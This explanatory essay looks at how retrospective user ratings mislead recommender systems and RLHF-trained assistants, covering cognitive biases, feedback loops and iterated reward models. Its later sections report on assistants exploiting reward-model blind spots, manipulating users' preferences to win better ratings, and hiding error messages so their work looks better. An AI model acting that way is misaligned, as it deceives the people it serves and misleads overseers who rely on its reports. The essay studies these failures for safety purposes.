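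Later research supports duration neglect more firmly than it supports a special role for peaks and endings. In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 results. Peak and end predicted later ratings well (a correlation of 0.58), but a plain average of all the moments did about as well, and duration had almost no effect. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* and report that the average best predicted how people rated ordinary days and holidays, and that the influence of peaks and endings faded over weeks. In *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*, Mah and Bernstein (2019) failed to replicate an earlier finding that a second, less attractive gift makes people less satisfied. People in their first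 experiment rated a Mars bar 5.72 out of 7, and a Mars bar followed by a lollipop 5.76.

For a feed, duration neglect is therefore the more serious problem. If people rate an evening by how enjoyable it was on average, one hour of amusing videos will earn the same rating as four, and the ratings will give the service no reason to let people stop earlier. Collecting more ratings won't help, because most people err in the same direction. Delaying the rating might, because people feel the ill effects of a late night the next day, unlike those of an extra 30 seconds in cold water.

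Endings could still matter where a company controls them. A company can seldom tell which video in a feed will be a person's last, but it can design the final screen of a lesson or a booking. Xie and Li (2026), in *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, added warmer colours and friendly cartoon figures to the last two screens of a vocabulary app. Decorating either screen raised students' later ratings of how the session had felt. The experiment had only 14 students in each group. Students who saw both decorated screens also remembered more words, so the higher ratings may partly reflect a better lesson. But a system trained to raise ratings would be rewarded for the higher ratings even if the decorations taught students nothing.

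### Helping people remember

The simplest remedy is to show people a log of what they watched and for how long. The review by Li and colleagues cites evidence that duration regains its influence on ratings when something draws attention to it. The cold-water experiment suggests that the log has to display viewing time prominently, since knowing which trial was longer wasn't enough for the students.

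A service could also leave duration out of the question and do the arithmetic itself. Suppose someone rates an hour of videos 7 out of 10 and a four-hour session 6, and says that their usual alternative, reading, would have earned 6.5. The value of each session compared with reading is

hours × (rating − rating of the alternative)

which gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for the short session and 4 × (−0.5) = −2 for the long one. The ratings differ by only one point, but one session was worth having and the other wasn't. This approach uses people's judgement for quality and the log for length, which the log records much more reliably.

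Asking users about specific items should help too, because people have less to misremember about a three-minute video than about a month of viewing. But these ratings still miss harms that build up over many items.

The timing of the first question also matters. Sinclair, Wang and Adcock (2024), in *First impressions or good endings?*, had people open boxes of objects with different values. Every box was worth the same in total, but in some the valuable objects came early. People who judged the boxes soon afterwards overvalued the ones with early rewards. People who first judged them after a night's delay liked boxes with a cluster of valuable objects equally, whether the cluster came at the beginning, middle or end. But people who had already judged the boxes on the first day still preferred early rewards the next day. A service that asks for a rating when a video ends and another a week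 later may therefore carry the error in the first answer into the second. It can avoid this by asking the two questions of different, randomly chosen users.

### Good advice and bad luck

Suppose an assistant recommends a $10 train to the airport that is on time 98 days out of 100, over a $60 taxi that is on time 95 days out of 100. The train breaks down, the user misses a flight and gives the advice one star. If the assistant had predicted a rating of 4.5 for the train and gives that prediction the weight of four ratings, as in the earlier example of pooling, its new prediction is (1 + 4 × 4.5) / 5 = 3.8. If the taxi's predicted rating is 4.2, an assistant that follows ratings will now recommend the taxi, which costs six times as much and is late more than twice as often.

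Outcome bias is the error of judging a decision by a result that the decision-maker couldn't have known. Baron and Hershey (1988) showed it with medical decisions and gambles in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, giving participants all the relevant information that the decision-maker had. Their first experiment had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Participants read about a man whose heart condition stopped him working. An operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. Participants learned that he or his physician had decided to go ahead, and whether the operation had succeeded, then rated the decision from −3 to 3.

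| Who decided | Rating after success | Rating after failure |
|---|---|---|
| The physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| The patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The gap was large for both the physician (1.1 standard deviations) and the patient (0.77). An assistant is more like the physician, because it advises or acts for someone else.

Outcome bias may not affect every kind of judgement equally. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* tested whether chance outcomes change people's judgements of how ethical a decision was, and its main analysis didn't confirm the original result. But users mostly judge whether advice was good, which is much closer to what Aiyer and colleagues tested.

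When thousands of people take the same recommended train, most arrive on time, and their ratings outweigh those of the unlucky few. Luck distorts ratings more when few people receive the same advice, such as whether to accept a particular job, because the service may never have a record of how that advice turned out for anyone else.

More ratings don't help when people misjudge a whole kind of advice. Suppose travel insurance costs $50 and one traveller in 20 has a $3,000 loss that it covers, so it pays back $150 on average. Of 20 travellers who buy it, 19 feel they paid for nothing and rate the advice 2, while the one who makes a claim rates it 5, for an average of 2.15. If the assistant had told them all to skip the insurance, 19 would have rated the advice 4 and one would have rated it 1, for an average of 3.85. A veto on anything rated below 3 would remove the better advice, and collecting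 a million ratings would only make these misleading averages more precise.

### Separating the decision from its result

Asking people to rate the decision and not the result may not stop the outcome from affecting their ratings. Aiyer and colleagues asked about the decision, and most participants thought the outcome should count. Even among those who said it shouldn't, ratings after good and bad outcomes differed by 0.64 standard deviations.

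Showing people both outcomes may work better. In the original experiment, each person judged several versions of the same case, and the effects were smaller, at 0.21 to 0.53. Some participants remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. The two experiments differed in other ways, so this is only a hint. An assistant could still tell the unlucky traveller that 98 of the last 100 trains had arrived on time, then ask whether the advice was sound.

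A service could also measure how strongly luck affects each person's judgments. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes a method in which people judge ten decisions, then judge them again a week later with different outcomes. The inconsistency in a person's answers measures their bias, and the researchers who devised the method report that this measure is reliable.

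A related error, hindsight bias, makes a result seem more predictable than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who were told how it ended thought that ending had been more likely than people who weren't told, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. The traveller whose train broke down may feel that any competent assistant would have predicted it. Good and bad luck can both cause this error, so part of it averages out, but assistants that take sensible risks will get more blame than they deserve. The remedy is to save the forecast when the assistant gives its advice and show it beside the rating question.

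People also remember their own choices as better than they were. *Misremembrance of Options Past* (Mather, Shafir and Johnson, 2000) describes experiments in which people chose between pairs of options, such as two job candidates, and were later asked which option each feature had belonged to. They tended to attribute good features to the option they had chosen and bad ones to the option they had rejected. An assistant that offers three hotels and lets the user pick may therefore get a better rating than one that books the same hotel itself. Averaging many ratings doesn't remove this bias, because it favours whatever people chose. Showing users the rejected hotels again, with their prices and reviews, would at least correct their memory of the facts.

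### People who disagree with themselves

People often give the same item different ratings on different days. In *Recommending and Evaluating Choices in a Virtual Community of Use* (Hill, Stead and colleagues, 1995), users of an early film recommender rated films again after six weeks, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.83. In *I Like It... I Like It Not* (Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, 2009), 118 people rated 100 films three times, and their ratings typically differed by 0.56 to 0.82 stars between two rounds. If both rounds were equally noisy, dividing those figures by √2 gives a typical error of about 0.4 to 0.6 stars for each rating.

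When people rate the same film differently on different occasions, the difference is mostly noise, so repeated ratings reduce it. *Rate It Again* (Amatriain and colleagues, 2009) found that asking people to re-rate films could improve predictions more than asking them to rate new ones. People were least consistent in the middle of the scale and most consistent at its ends. A service can therefore trust a one-star rating more than the difference between a 3 and a 4. This makes ratings better for ruling options out than for ranking two options whose scores differ by 0.1.

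Showing people a predicted rating also shifts their own ratings towards it. Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, asked users of the film site MovieLens to re-rate films while the site displayed a predicted rating that was sometimes a star too high or too low. Users' ratings moved towards the false prediction. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, found the same with television programmes and jokes that people had just seen or read. The effect grew in proportion to the error in the prediction and was weaker when people had reason to doubt the system.

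Suppose someone's own opinion of a video is 2.8, the service displays a prediction of 4.5, and the rating moves three tenths of the way towards it. The person will give 2.8 + 0.3 × 1.7 ≈ 3.3, and a video that should have failed a veto at 3 will pass. If the service displays the same inflated prediction to everyone, averaging ratings won't correct the error. The service can easily avoid this by hiding its prediction until the person has answered.

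Some people also rate more strictly than others. A constant difference in strictness doesn't change the order of one person's recommendations, but it does change which ones pass a veto. The usual correction subtracts each person's average rating. But someone who rates everything 2 because the feed is terrible then looks the same as a strict rater with a decent feed, so the correction erases the complaint. Comparing two recommended videos has the same weakness. It would be better to compare the feed with something outside it, for example by asking whether the person would rather have spent the evening without the app.

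### Kind and flattering answers

On many services nearly every rating is close to the maximum. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found that ratings in an online labour market rose over the years by more than improvements in the work could explain. Raters don't want to harm the worker. As average scores rise, four stars starts to look like a punishment, so more people give five.

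If retrospective ratings decided which creators reach an audience, kind people would be reluctant to give low ones. The more weight a service gave the ratings, the more harm a low one would do, and the more reluctant they would be. Kindness nearly always raises the score, so it biases the ratings upward. It also destroys information, because if almost everything gets a 5, the difference between a predicted 4.8 and 4.9 may depend on a few raters' bad moods.

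Private ratings reduce the pressure, though perhaps only while users believe the ratings won't affect the worker. Changing the labels also helps. Garg and Johari (2021), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, tested answer scales on an online labour market and found that specific descriptions, with several grades of praise, produced lower ratings that revealed more about the quality of the work. A feed could replace its five-star option with "one of the best things I saw this month".

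People may also give ratings that protect their self-image. When Netflix replaced its five stars with a thumbs-up and thumbs-down in 2017, its executives noted that members gave serious documentaries high ratings and then watched light comedies. Those high ratings can be accurate, since someone can find a documentary demanding and still be glad they watched it. They are errors when a person was bored, learned nothing and stopped after ten minutes, but still gave the documentary five stars.

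People may rate films to fit their idea of what a cultured person watches, and because many share that idea, averaging their ratings doesn't remove the bias. *Sensitive Questions in Surveys* (Tourangeau and Yan, 2007) reports that people admit more on a questionnaire they fill in themselves than to an interviewer. But app surveys already work that way, and people can flatter themselves even in private. Asking "Did you enjoy it?" and "Are you glad you watched it?" separately seems more promising, because people can then admit they were bored without denying that the film was worthwhile. Showing people that they stopped watching after ten minutes also makes a flattering answer harder to give.

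### Errors that precedence makes worse

Giving ratings precedence can turn random noise into a systematic error. Suppose ten videos all deserve a 4 and the service's predicted ratings have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest prediction will average about 4.8. With 500 such videos, it will average about 5.5 if nothing caps the scale. A service that ranks strictly by predicted rating therefore tends to pick the videos it overrates most, and the error grows with the number of candidates. Pooling greatly reduces this error.

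A bias that applies equally to every item, such as one person's generosity, doesn't change the order of the items. Biases that favour some items over others do more damage, and giving ratings strict priority removes the evidence that could have corrected them. Suppose the service predicts that someone will rate a documentary 4.6 and watch five minutes of it, and will rate a comedy 4.2 and watch all 25 minutes. With the weighted rule, the short viewing time can count against the documentary. Under strict priority it can't, so the service will recommend documentaries every night. A model trained on flattering ratings will learn to predict them, so using ratings as the target is safer only if some of the ratings are honest.

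Letting ratings override viewing logs does the most harm in the case of duration neglect, people's tendency to ignore how long an experience lasted when they rate it. Someone's use of a feed can grow from one hour an evening to four without lowering the feed's ratings, and the log that recorded the increase then has no effect on training. Training should still use the log, but a long session should sometimes count against a feed instead of in its favor, as it usually does.

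A veto has the opposite weakness to strict priority. Inflated ratings have no effect above the threshold, so the documentary and the comedy would both pass and the service would choose between them by viewing time. But undeserved low ratings have a larger effect, because a single missed flight can rule out a good train and a widespread dislike of paying for nothing can rule out insurance. Requiring several low ratings before a veto takes effect would keep the train available. To keep insurance available, the service would have to calculate what the advice was worth from the money people paid and received, and give that figure priority over their ratings.

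## Feedback loops through the data

A service's recommendations determine which ratings it receives, and those ratings determine what it recommends next. Researchers call this cycle a feedback loop. It can cause the service to learn the wrong lesson even if everyone rates accurately and nobody's tastes or judgement ever change.

### A topic that never gets a second chance

Suppose someone would rate videos on topic A 4.2 on average and videos on topic B 3.6. The first video they see on A is poor, and they give it a 2, while their ratings for B average 3.6. A service that always picks the topic with the higher average rating will now recommend only B. Because it never shows A again, A's average stays at 2, and the person keeps getting the topic they like less.

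A service that follows ratings soon corrects an average that starts too high, though it may never correct one that starts too low. If A deserved only a 3.0 but its first rating was a 5, the service would keep recommending A and collecting typical ratings. After three of them, A's average would be (5 + 3 × 3.0) / 4 = 3.5, and the service would switch to B.

This kind of bad luck needn't be rare. If the person's ratings of A vary around 4.2 with a standard deviation of 1, about 27% of first ratings will fall below 3.6.

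To correct the error, the service has to show A some of the time despite its low average. Three more ratings at the typical 4.2 would raise A's average to (2 + 3 × 4.2) / 4 = 3.65, which is enough to overtake B. If one recommendation in ten goes to A and the person rates every video, this takes about thirty recommendations. Pooling the person's ratings with other people's makes the error smaller, but A still ranks below B. With the numbers used earlier for pooling, A's predicted rating after its first rating of 2 is (2 + 4 × 3.5) / 5 = 3.2, and A needs four more typical ratings to overtake B.

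Strict priority for ratings makes this trap worse, and so does a veto, because a topic that the service has removed can't get the ratings that would bring it back. With a weighted score, A may return to the screen and get another rating if the service expects the person to watch a video on it for a long time. Enough viewing time can outweigh a low rating, which is a weakness of weighting but an advantage when the low rating was a fluke.

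People's own choices also limit what they rate. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (Yao, Halpern and colleagues, 2020) models choosing an item and rating it as separate steps, and only chosen items can get a rating. Someone who scrolls past every documentary never rates one, even if they might have liked it.

The same loop can make different people look alike. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, give the example of two film viewers. One likes drama and horror, the other drama and science fiction. By chance, the service first recommends a drama to both. Both rate it highly, so the service keeps recommending dramas, gets more high ratings, and treats the two viewers as having the same taste. Every rating is accurate, but the service never recommends the horror and science fiction films that would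 reveal the difference.

### Do loops make people more alike?

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users whose preferences never changed. At each step, every user chose one item, based partly on their preferences and partly on the order in which the system listed the items. The researchers measured the overlap between two users' choices as the number of items both had chosen divided by the number at least one had chosen. They compared this with the overlap under an ideal system that knew exactly how much each user would value each item.

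When the system learned from users' choices only once, similar users' choices became slightly too alike for a while and then returned to the ideal level of similarity. When it retrained at every step, the excess similarity kept growing, with no corresponding gain in how much users valued their choices. Users whose choices had become most like someone else's generally lost the most value. *T-RECS* (2021), which introduces a software tool for such simulations, repeated the experiment with 400 runs for each system and got broadly similar results.

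Newer simulations start from real data. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) used purchase histories from Amazon and listening histories from the music site Last.fm, then simulated two more years under eight recommender systems that retrained every month. It varied how often users followed the recommendations, from never to always. After two years, users who followed them more often had usually spread their choices more evenly, especially on Last.fm. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) had concluded from the Amazon data that the loop makes individuals' purchases more diverse. But the later study also tracked each simulation month by month, and individual diversity fell in all of them.

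It fell even when the simulated users never followed a recommendation, so the recommender can't be the only cause. When they chose for themselves, they picked mostly from popular items and items they had chosen before, which may be enough to narrow the range of items in anyone's history.

The effect on the whole population depended on the algorithm and the type of product. Barlacchi and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all items sell equally and approaches 1 if a few items take nearly all the sales. Under one algorithm, the coefficient for Amazon rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. Under three algorithms, the overlap between users' purchases more than doubled. On Last.fm, concentration changed little and overlap rose by 15% at most.

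People can also narrow their own choices for sensible reasons. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) models someone who enjoys a film and learns that similar films are probably good, but remains unsure about the rest, so they pick another similar film. Recommendations tell them about good films elsewhere, which widens their range. But because everyone gets much the same information, people's choices become more alike. The model was meant to explain a 2014 field study by Nguyen and colleagues, in which even people who didn't follow recommendations watched increasingly similar films.

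According to the review by Barlacchi and colleagues, some field experiments found that recommendations broadened individuals' choices while concentrating overall demand, and others found that people's listening became less diverse over time. Comparing people with and without recommendations also can't show how much of the difference comes from retraining on the system's own data. To measure that, researchers would need to follow a service for a long time, and companies seldom give outsiders the data. Feedback loops plausibly make people more alike, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

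Most of this work also concerns behaviour rather than ratings. Barlacchi and colleagues left out rating data because people rate an item once but may buy it or listen to it many times. None of these simulations includes a delay between seeing an item and judging it.

### When the rating model chases its own mistakes

With only two topics, new ratings correct a service's tendency to pick items that its model overrates, for example by bringing down an undeserved 5 for topic A. But a chat assistant can write a practically unlimited number of replies, so it can always find new ones that the reward model overrates.

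Researchers first studied the problem with reward models that stayed fixed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2023 that as training pushes a language model harder towards a high predicted reward, the true quality of its replies eventually falls. This is called reward-model over-optimisation, a case of Goodhart's law. A common response is iterated RLHF, in which developers collect judgements of the assistant's latest replies, retrain the reward model on them, train the assistant again, and repeat.

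Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that this can fail too. They split the predicted rating of a reply into two parts:

predicted rating = true value + error

Training raises the reward model's score without separating the error in it from the rest, so the assistant drifts towards replies that the model greatly overrates. People then rate those replies and the reward model improves on them, but by then the assistant has moved on to other replies that the model overrates. Gauthier and colleagues call this "alignment collapse", in which the assistant exploits the reward model's blind spots and the resulting data reinforce the model's errors.

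They trace the problem to something that ordinary training leaves out. Each reply earns a score now and, once people have judged it, also changes the scores that the reward model will give later. A system that planned ahead would maximise the sum of both effects, while ordinary training considers only the first. The proposed fix, foresighted policy optimization, restores an approximation of the second. In its simplest form, the assistant maximises

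adjusted score = r − γ × s × (r − u)

Here r is the predicted rating, u is the rating people would really give, s measures how strongly the reward model's score for a reply changes when the model trains on that reply, and γ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose γ × s = 0.5. A flattering reply with a predicted rating of 4.5 and a true rating of 3.0 gets an adjusted score of 4.5 − 0.75 = 3.75. A plainer reply with a predicted rating of 3.9 and a true rating of 4.1 gets 3.9 + 0.1 = 4.0, so it now scores higher than the flattering one.

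Nobody knows u for a reply that people haven't rated, so the practical version estimates the error from the reward model's last update. If retraining has just lowered a reply's score, the old score was probably too high, and the assistant should expect the score to fall further.

Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on a small language model, with another AI model standing in for the human raters. A third AI model then compared the trained models' answers to 817 questions designed to elicit false claims. The version that could look up the raters' true preferences beat standard training 440 to 256, with 121 ties. The practical version won 242 to 201, with 374 ties, so the advantage a company could actually obtain is small.

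Simpler remedies may also work. In a toy problem where the researchers knew the true value of every action, a larger reward model largely prevented the collapse, and so did training on all past ratings. Training on only the latest 500 ratings didn't reliably help. In the language test, the researchers trained only the reward model's final layer, which made it unusually limited, so standard training may do better in a company's full-sized system.

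Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, give further reason to think collapse is avoidable. They ran four rounds of iterated RLHF on small models, using a much larger reward model in place of human raters. Heavy training drove the replies' true scores below zero in the first round, but the scores stayed positive in the fourth if each round restarted from the original assistant. The gap between predicted and true scores shrank from round to round, although most methods gained little after the third and some over-optimisation always remained.

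Combining the judgements from all the rounds worked best, which agrees with the toy result. Continuing to train the previous round's assistant was risky, because an assistant that had learned to exploit the reward model often couldn't recover even after the reward model improved. A company that wants to train on retrospective ratings should therefore keep its old ratings and its old models.

None of these methods can correct errors in the ratings themselves, such as sincere thanks for a booking that never went through.

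### Creators and sellers adapt too

The people who make a service's content also adapt to what it recommends. *T-RECS* adds creators to the simulation by Chaney and colleagues. Each creator starts by making many kinds of items, then shifts towards the kinds that users have recently chosen. Creators came to make a narrower range of items under every recommender system tested, and the effect was strongest when the system recommended popular items or items a user's friends had chosen.

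The simulated creators narrowed their range even when the system recommended items at random, so their response to feedback was enough to cause the narrowing. Narrowing isn't necessarily bad. A cook who stops making travel videos because viewers prefer the recipes has learned something useful, and different creators can still specialise in different things. The simulated creators responded to what users chose, not to ratings, and they followed a simple rule that real creators may not follow.

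If a service prioritized retrospective ratings, creators would have a reason to make things that people are glad to have seen. A video that helps people fix their brakes would reach more people than one with an exciting title and bad advice. But creators would also have a reason to add things that raise ratings without improving the video, such as a cheerful ending or a request for five stars.

Few creators would learn much from the ratings directly. If one view in 10,000 produces a rating, as at Kuaishou, a video with 50,000 views gets about five. But creators can see how many people the service shows their video to, which depends on the predicted rating. They would therefore learn to make videos that get high predicted ratings, and with many thousands of them trying variations, some would find what the model overrates. Honest creators could do this by accident, without knowing they were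 exploiting an error.

Krauth and colleagues note that items which become popular early can keep outranking newer ones simply because the system has more data about them. If a new creator's videos start with a predicted rating of 3.5, the population average, and dozens of established videos have predictions above 4, a service that always shows the videos with the highest predicted ratings first may never show the new ones.

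### Showing things at random

The most direct way to break an exposure loop is to choose some recommendations at random. If all of them were random, past ratings would not influence future data, but the recommendations would be useless. Randomizing a tenth of them does much less harm. If A is the worse topic, with a mean rating of 3.0 against B's 3.6, giving it one recommendation in ten lowers the average rating by only 0.06.

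The number of recommendations needed grows with the number of options. If a hundred topics share that tenth equally, each gets one recommendation in a thousand, so collecting three ratings of each takes 3,000 recommendations, even if the person rates everything. A service can use that tenth better by recommending topics with few ratings more often than topics with many.

Some things shouldn't be tried at random. A service that occasionally shows betting videos to someone who has rejected them, to check whether their preferences have changed, may do more harm than it prevents. An assistant shouldn't book a random flight to find out how its user would rate the trip, though it could offer the flight as a second option.

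### Weighting by the chance of being shown

A service can also correct the data it already has. Suppose someone would rate documentaries 4.5 at weekends and 2.5 on weekdays, when they are tired. The service has partly learned this and shows a documentary on 80% of weekend evenings and 10% of weekday evenings. Over 100 evenings of each kind, it collects 80 ratings of 4.5 and 10 ratings of 2.5, which average about 4.3. If it relied on that average and showed documentaries on all 200 evenings, the ratings would average only 3.5.

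The remedy uses the same arithmetic as the correction for people who don't answer surveys, but p is now the probability that the service would show the item at that moment:

weighted mean = Σ (rating / p) / Σ (1 / p)

Each weekend rating counts as 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 ratings and each weekday rating as 1 / 0.1 = 10. The weighted mean is (100 × 4.5 + 100 × 2.5) / 200 = 3.5, which is correct. To train a larger model, engineers divide each rating's contribution to the training objective by p in the same way.

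A service chooses the probability of recommending each item, so it only has to record these probabilities, an advantage it lacks with survey response. Chaney and colleagues urge companies to log what the recommender was doing alongside what users did. In a preliminary test, they found that weighting could make simulated users both less alike and better off.

Weighting has two drawbacks. As with surveys, it magnifies individual mistakes, since the rating of an item that had a one in a thousand chance of being shown counts a thousand times. It also works only if every item had some chance of being shown. In the first example, the service never shows A again, so there are no new ratings to weight. In *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) consider this the central problem in evaluating recommender systems, because corrections for past exposure can't accurately estimate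 the value of good items that a user never saw.

### Causal adjustment

Krauth and colleagues ask the causal question of how people would rate an item if the service showed it to them regardless of its guesses about them, rather than how they rated what the service chose to show them. The answer doesn't depend on those guesses, so a model trained to predict it avoids the feedback loop.

When every item always has some chance of being shown, causal adjustment for feedback loops (CAFL) amounts to weighting each rating by 1 / p, where p is the item's probability of being shown. But many services never recommend the same film twice, so a film's probability drops to zero once someone has seen it. In those cases, CAFL uses the person's rating from a time when the service could have shown the film. Engineers can add CAFL to most existing systems by changing the weights in training. In simulations,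 it produced better recommendations than earlier corrections and reduced the excess similarity between users that the loop had caused.

The correction assumes that a person's opinion of an item stays the same over time, that recommending one item doesn't affect the ratings of others shown at the same moment, and that every item had some chance of reaching every person at some point. The first assumption often fails because people can tire of a topic and recommendations can change their tastes. Krauth and colleagues suggest adding a model of how preferences change, but then the correction is only as good as that model.

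### Are slow ratings safer than clicks?

A click can affect the next recommendation within seconds. Yao and colleagues point out that a service usually updates its picture of the user after every interaction, even when it leaves its model unchanged. A rating that arrives a week later takes effect more slowly. In the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, a single round of learning did little lasting damage and repeated rounds did more. A loop that runs through weekly ratings should therefore build up errors more slowly than one that runs through clicks.

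But the errors that a system trained on ratings does make will last longer, because ratings arrive slowly and those that would correct an error are much rarer. Suppose someone sees twenty recommendations a day, two of them on topic A. With watch time, every view produces a usable signal, so three more signals about A would take a day and a half. If the person rated one view in a hundred, three ratings would take 150 days. At Kuaishou's rate of one in 10,000, they would take about 41 years. Pooling ratings across users helps the service learn quickly what people in general think of A, but not that this person likes it more than most.

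The mistake would also be hard to see. If the service predicts that the person will rate B 3.6 and they do, the model looks accurate and the user looks fairly contented. The service can't tell from the ratings that they would have preferred A. It might be able to tell from their behaviour, for example if they search for A or watch a video on it that a friend sent them. A service that gives ratings precedence could still use such behaviour to choose which topics to try again, then use the person's next ratings to decide whether to keep recommending them.

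## Systems that change the person who rates them

Feedback loops in the data can mislead a service about someone whose tastes stay the same, but recommendations can also change people. Suppose an assistant spends three months persuading someone that day trading is a sensible way to save for retirement, then asks them to rate its advice. They give it five stars because they now agree with it about trading, though they would have given the same advice one star three months earlier.

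Training strengthens whatever behavior raises the ratings. An assistant can raise them by giving better advice or by changing how people judge the advice, and the rating looks the same in both cases. If changing people's judgment is easier, training will tend to produce an assistant that does so, even if nobody intends it. An objective that rewards changing people instead of serving them creates what researchers call an influence incentive.

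Retrospective ratings seem especially exposed to this problem. An assistant rated a month after a reply has had a month of conversations in which to affect the rater, rather than just one. Giving the later rating precedence adds to the danger, because it can then override evidence that the person objected at first.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

The standard theory of reinforcement learning assumes that a person's preferences are fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, a person has a changeable state, θ, which covers their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge the system's actions. R(t, θ) is the value of the system's action at step t according to someone in state θ. Over h steps, the person moves from state θ₀ to state θₕ.

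A designer then has to choose whose judgement to add up:

- real-time reward = Σ R(t, θₜ), where the person judges each step as it happens
- final reward = Σ R(t, θₕ), where the person judges every step at the end
- initial reward = Σ R(t, θ₀), where the person's original preferences decide the value of every step

Feeds that use reinforcement learning to raise engagement come closest to real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues compare RLHF to final reward because annotators judge a reply after reading it. Retrospective ratings match final reward even more closely.

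In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing. Bob values the content at −100 as he is now and at +100 once he believes in conspiracies. If doing nothing is worth 0, showing him the content at every step has these totals:

| Steps | Real-time reward | Final reward | Initial reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 100 | −100 |
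| 2 | 0 | 200 | −200 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | −300 |

Under real-time reward, Bob's first objection counts against the system, so converting him produces a net gain only from the third step. Under final reward, the gain is immediate because only his views after conversion count. Carroll and colleagues therefore call final reward a "carte blanche" for influence.

Even if a service asks for ratings every week instead of only at the end, each rating comes from someone the recommendation has already affected. In Bob's case, a delay of one step is enough for this to happen.

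The case for final reward is that people's judgements improve with time, as the shoppers' did when they discovered what their new televisions could do. But the formula treats learning and manipulation alike. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. If the conspiracy content is replaced with a running programme, for example, Bob becomes someone who hated exercise and now loves it. Most people would trust the later Bob about running and the earlier Bob about conspiracies, but the numbers don't capture the reason for that difference.

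### Seven other ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. Each of the other seven either still rewards unwanted influence in some cases or becomes too cautious to be useful:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Influence pays off if enough time remains to benefit from it |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It locks in early preferences, including bad ones |
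| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | It gives up on helping people improve beyond that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system must leave their development unchanged | It often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all later steps | It still rewards clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose that version |
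| Unambiguous desirability | Every version of the person that could come about | It often permits only doing nothing |

Initial reward scores a system by the preferences Bob started with, so the system can't gain by changing them. But it also holds the system to those preferences after the person's own have changed. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later changes her mind. Under initial reward, the assistant would go on refusing for as long as she used it. And if Bob already believed in conspiracies when the system learned his preferences, the system would work to keep him believing in them.

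A system that optimizes initial reward can even change the person whose wishes it is supposed to respect. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants to be a poet, although that life would make him miserable. A system that follows his original wish will push him into poetry and keep encouraging him long after he has come to hate it.

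Making the system look less far ahead doesn't solve the problem either. A system that considers only the next step can't carry out a month-long plan, which rules out some kinds of manipulation, but it also can't account for the trust that clickbait destroys. A system that looks further ahead can account for that loss of trust, but it can also benefit from influencing people slowly. Delaying ratings so that people have time to discover bad advice therefore also gives the system more time to change their minds about it.

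### When the rater sees only part of what happened

What a rater knows is often the easiest thing about them to change. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse RLHF when people see only part of the assistant's work they are judging. In their example, an assistant installs software by typing commands, and the user judges the result from the log. The assistant can send error messages where the user won't see them.

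Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to the user and leaving the computer alone is worth 0. If the log shows an error, the user knows the installation failed and values the work at −5. If the log is blank, the user may think there is a 90% chance that the assistant did nothing and a 10% chance that it hid a failure, and so value the work at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5. Hiding the error makes the work look 4.5 points better without fixing anything, so training on the user's ratings will reward hiding it.

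Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe a less obvious failure, overjustification, where a system leaves the user worse off in order to make a good impression. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10, but after reading a short log, the user sees a 60% chance that it worked and a 40% chance that the assistant did nothing. The user then values it at 6. A long, cluttered log would remove all doubt but waste time worth 1, so the user would value the work at 9. Training favours the long log, although the user would have been better off with the short one.

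The paper proves that if ordinary RLHF learns a policy that falls short of the best one in such a setting, the policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, assuming that the same events always look the same to the rater. If the developers know what raters can see and what they infer from it, they can sometimes correct for the raters' limited view. In other cases, several sets of preferences would produce exactly the same feedback, so collecting more of it can't reveal the right one.

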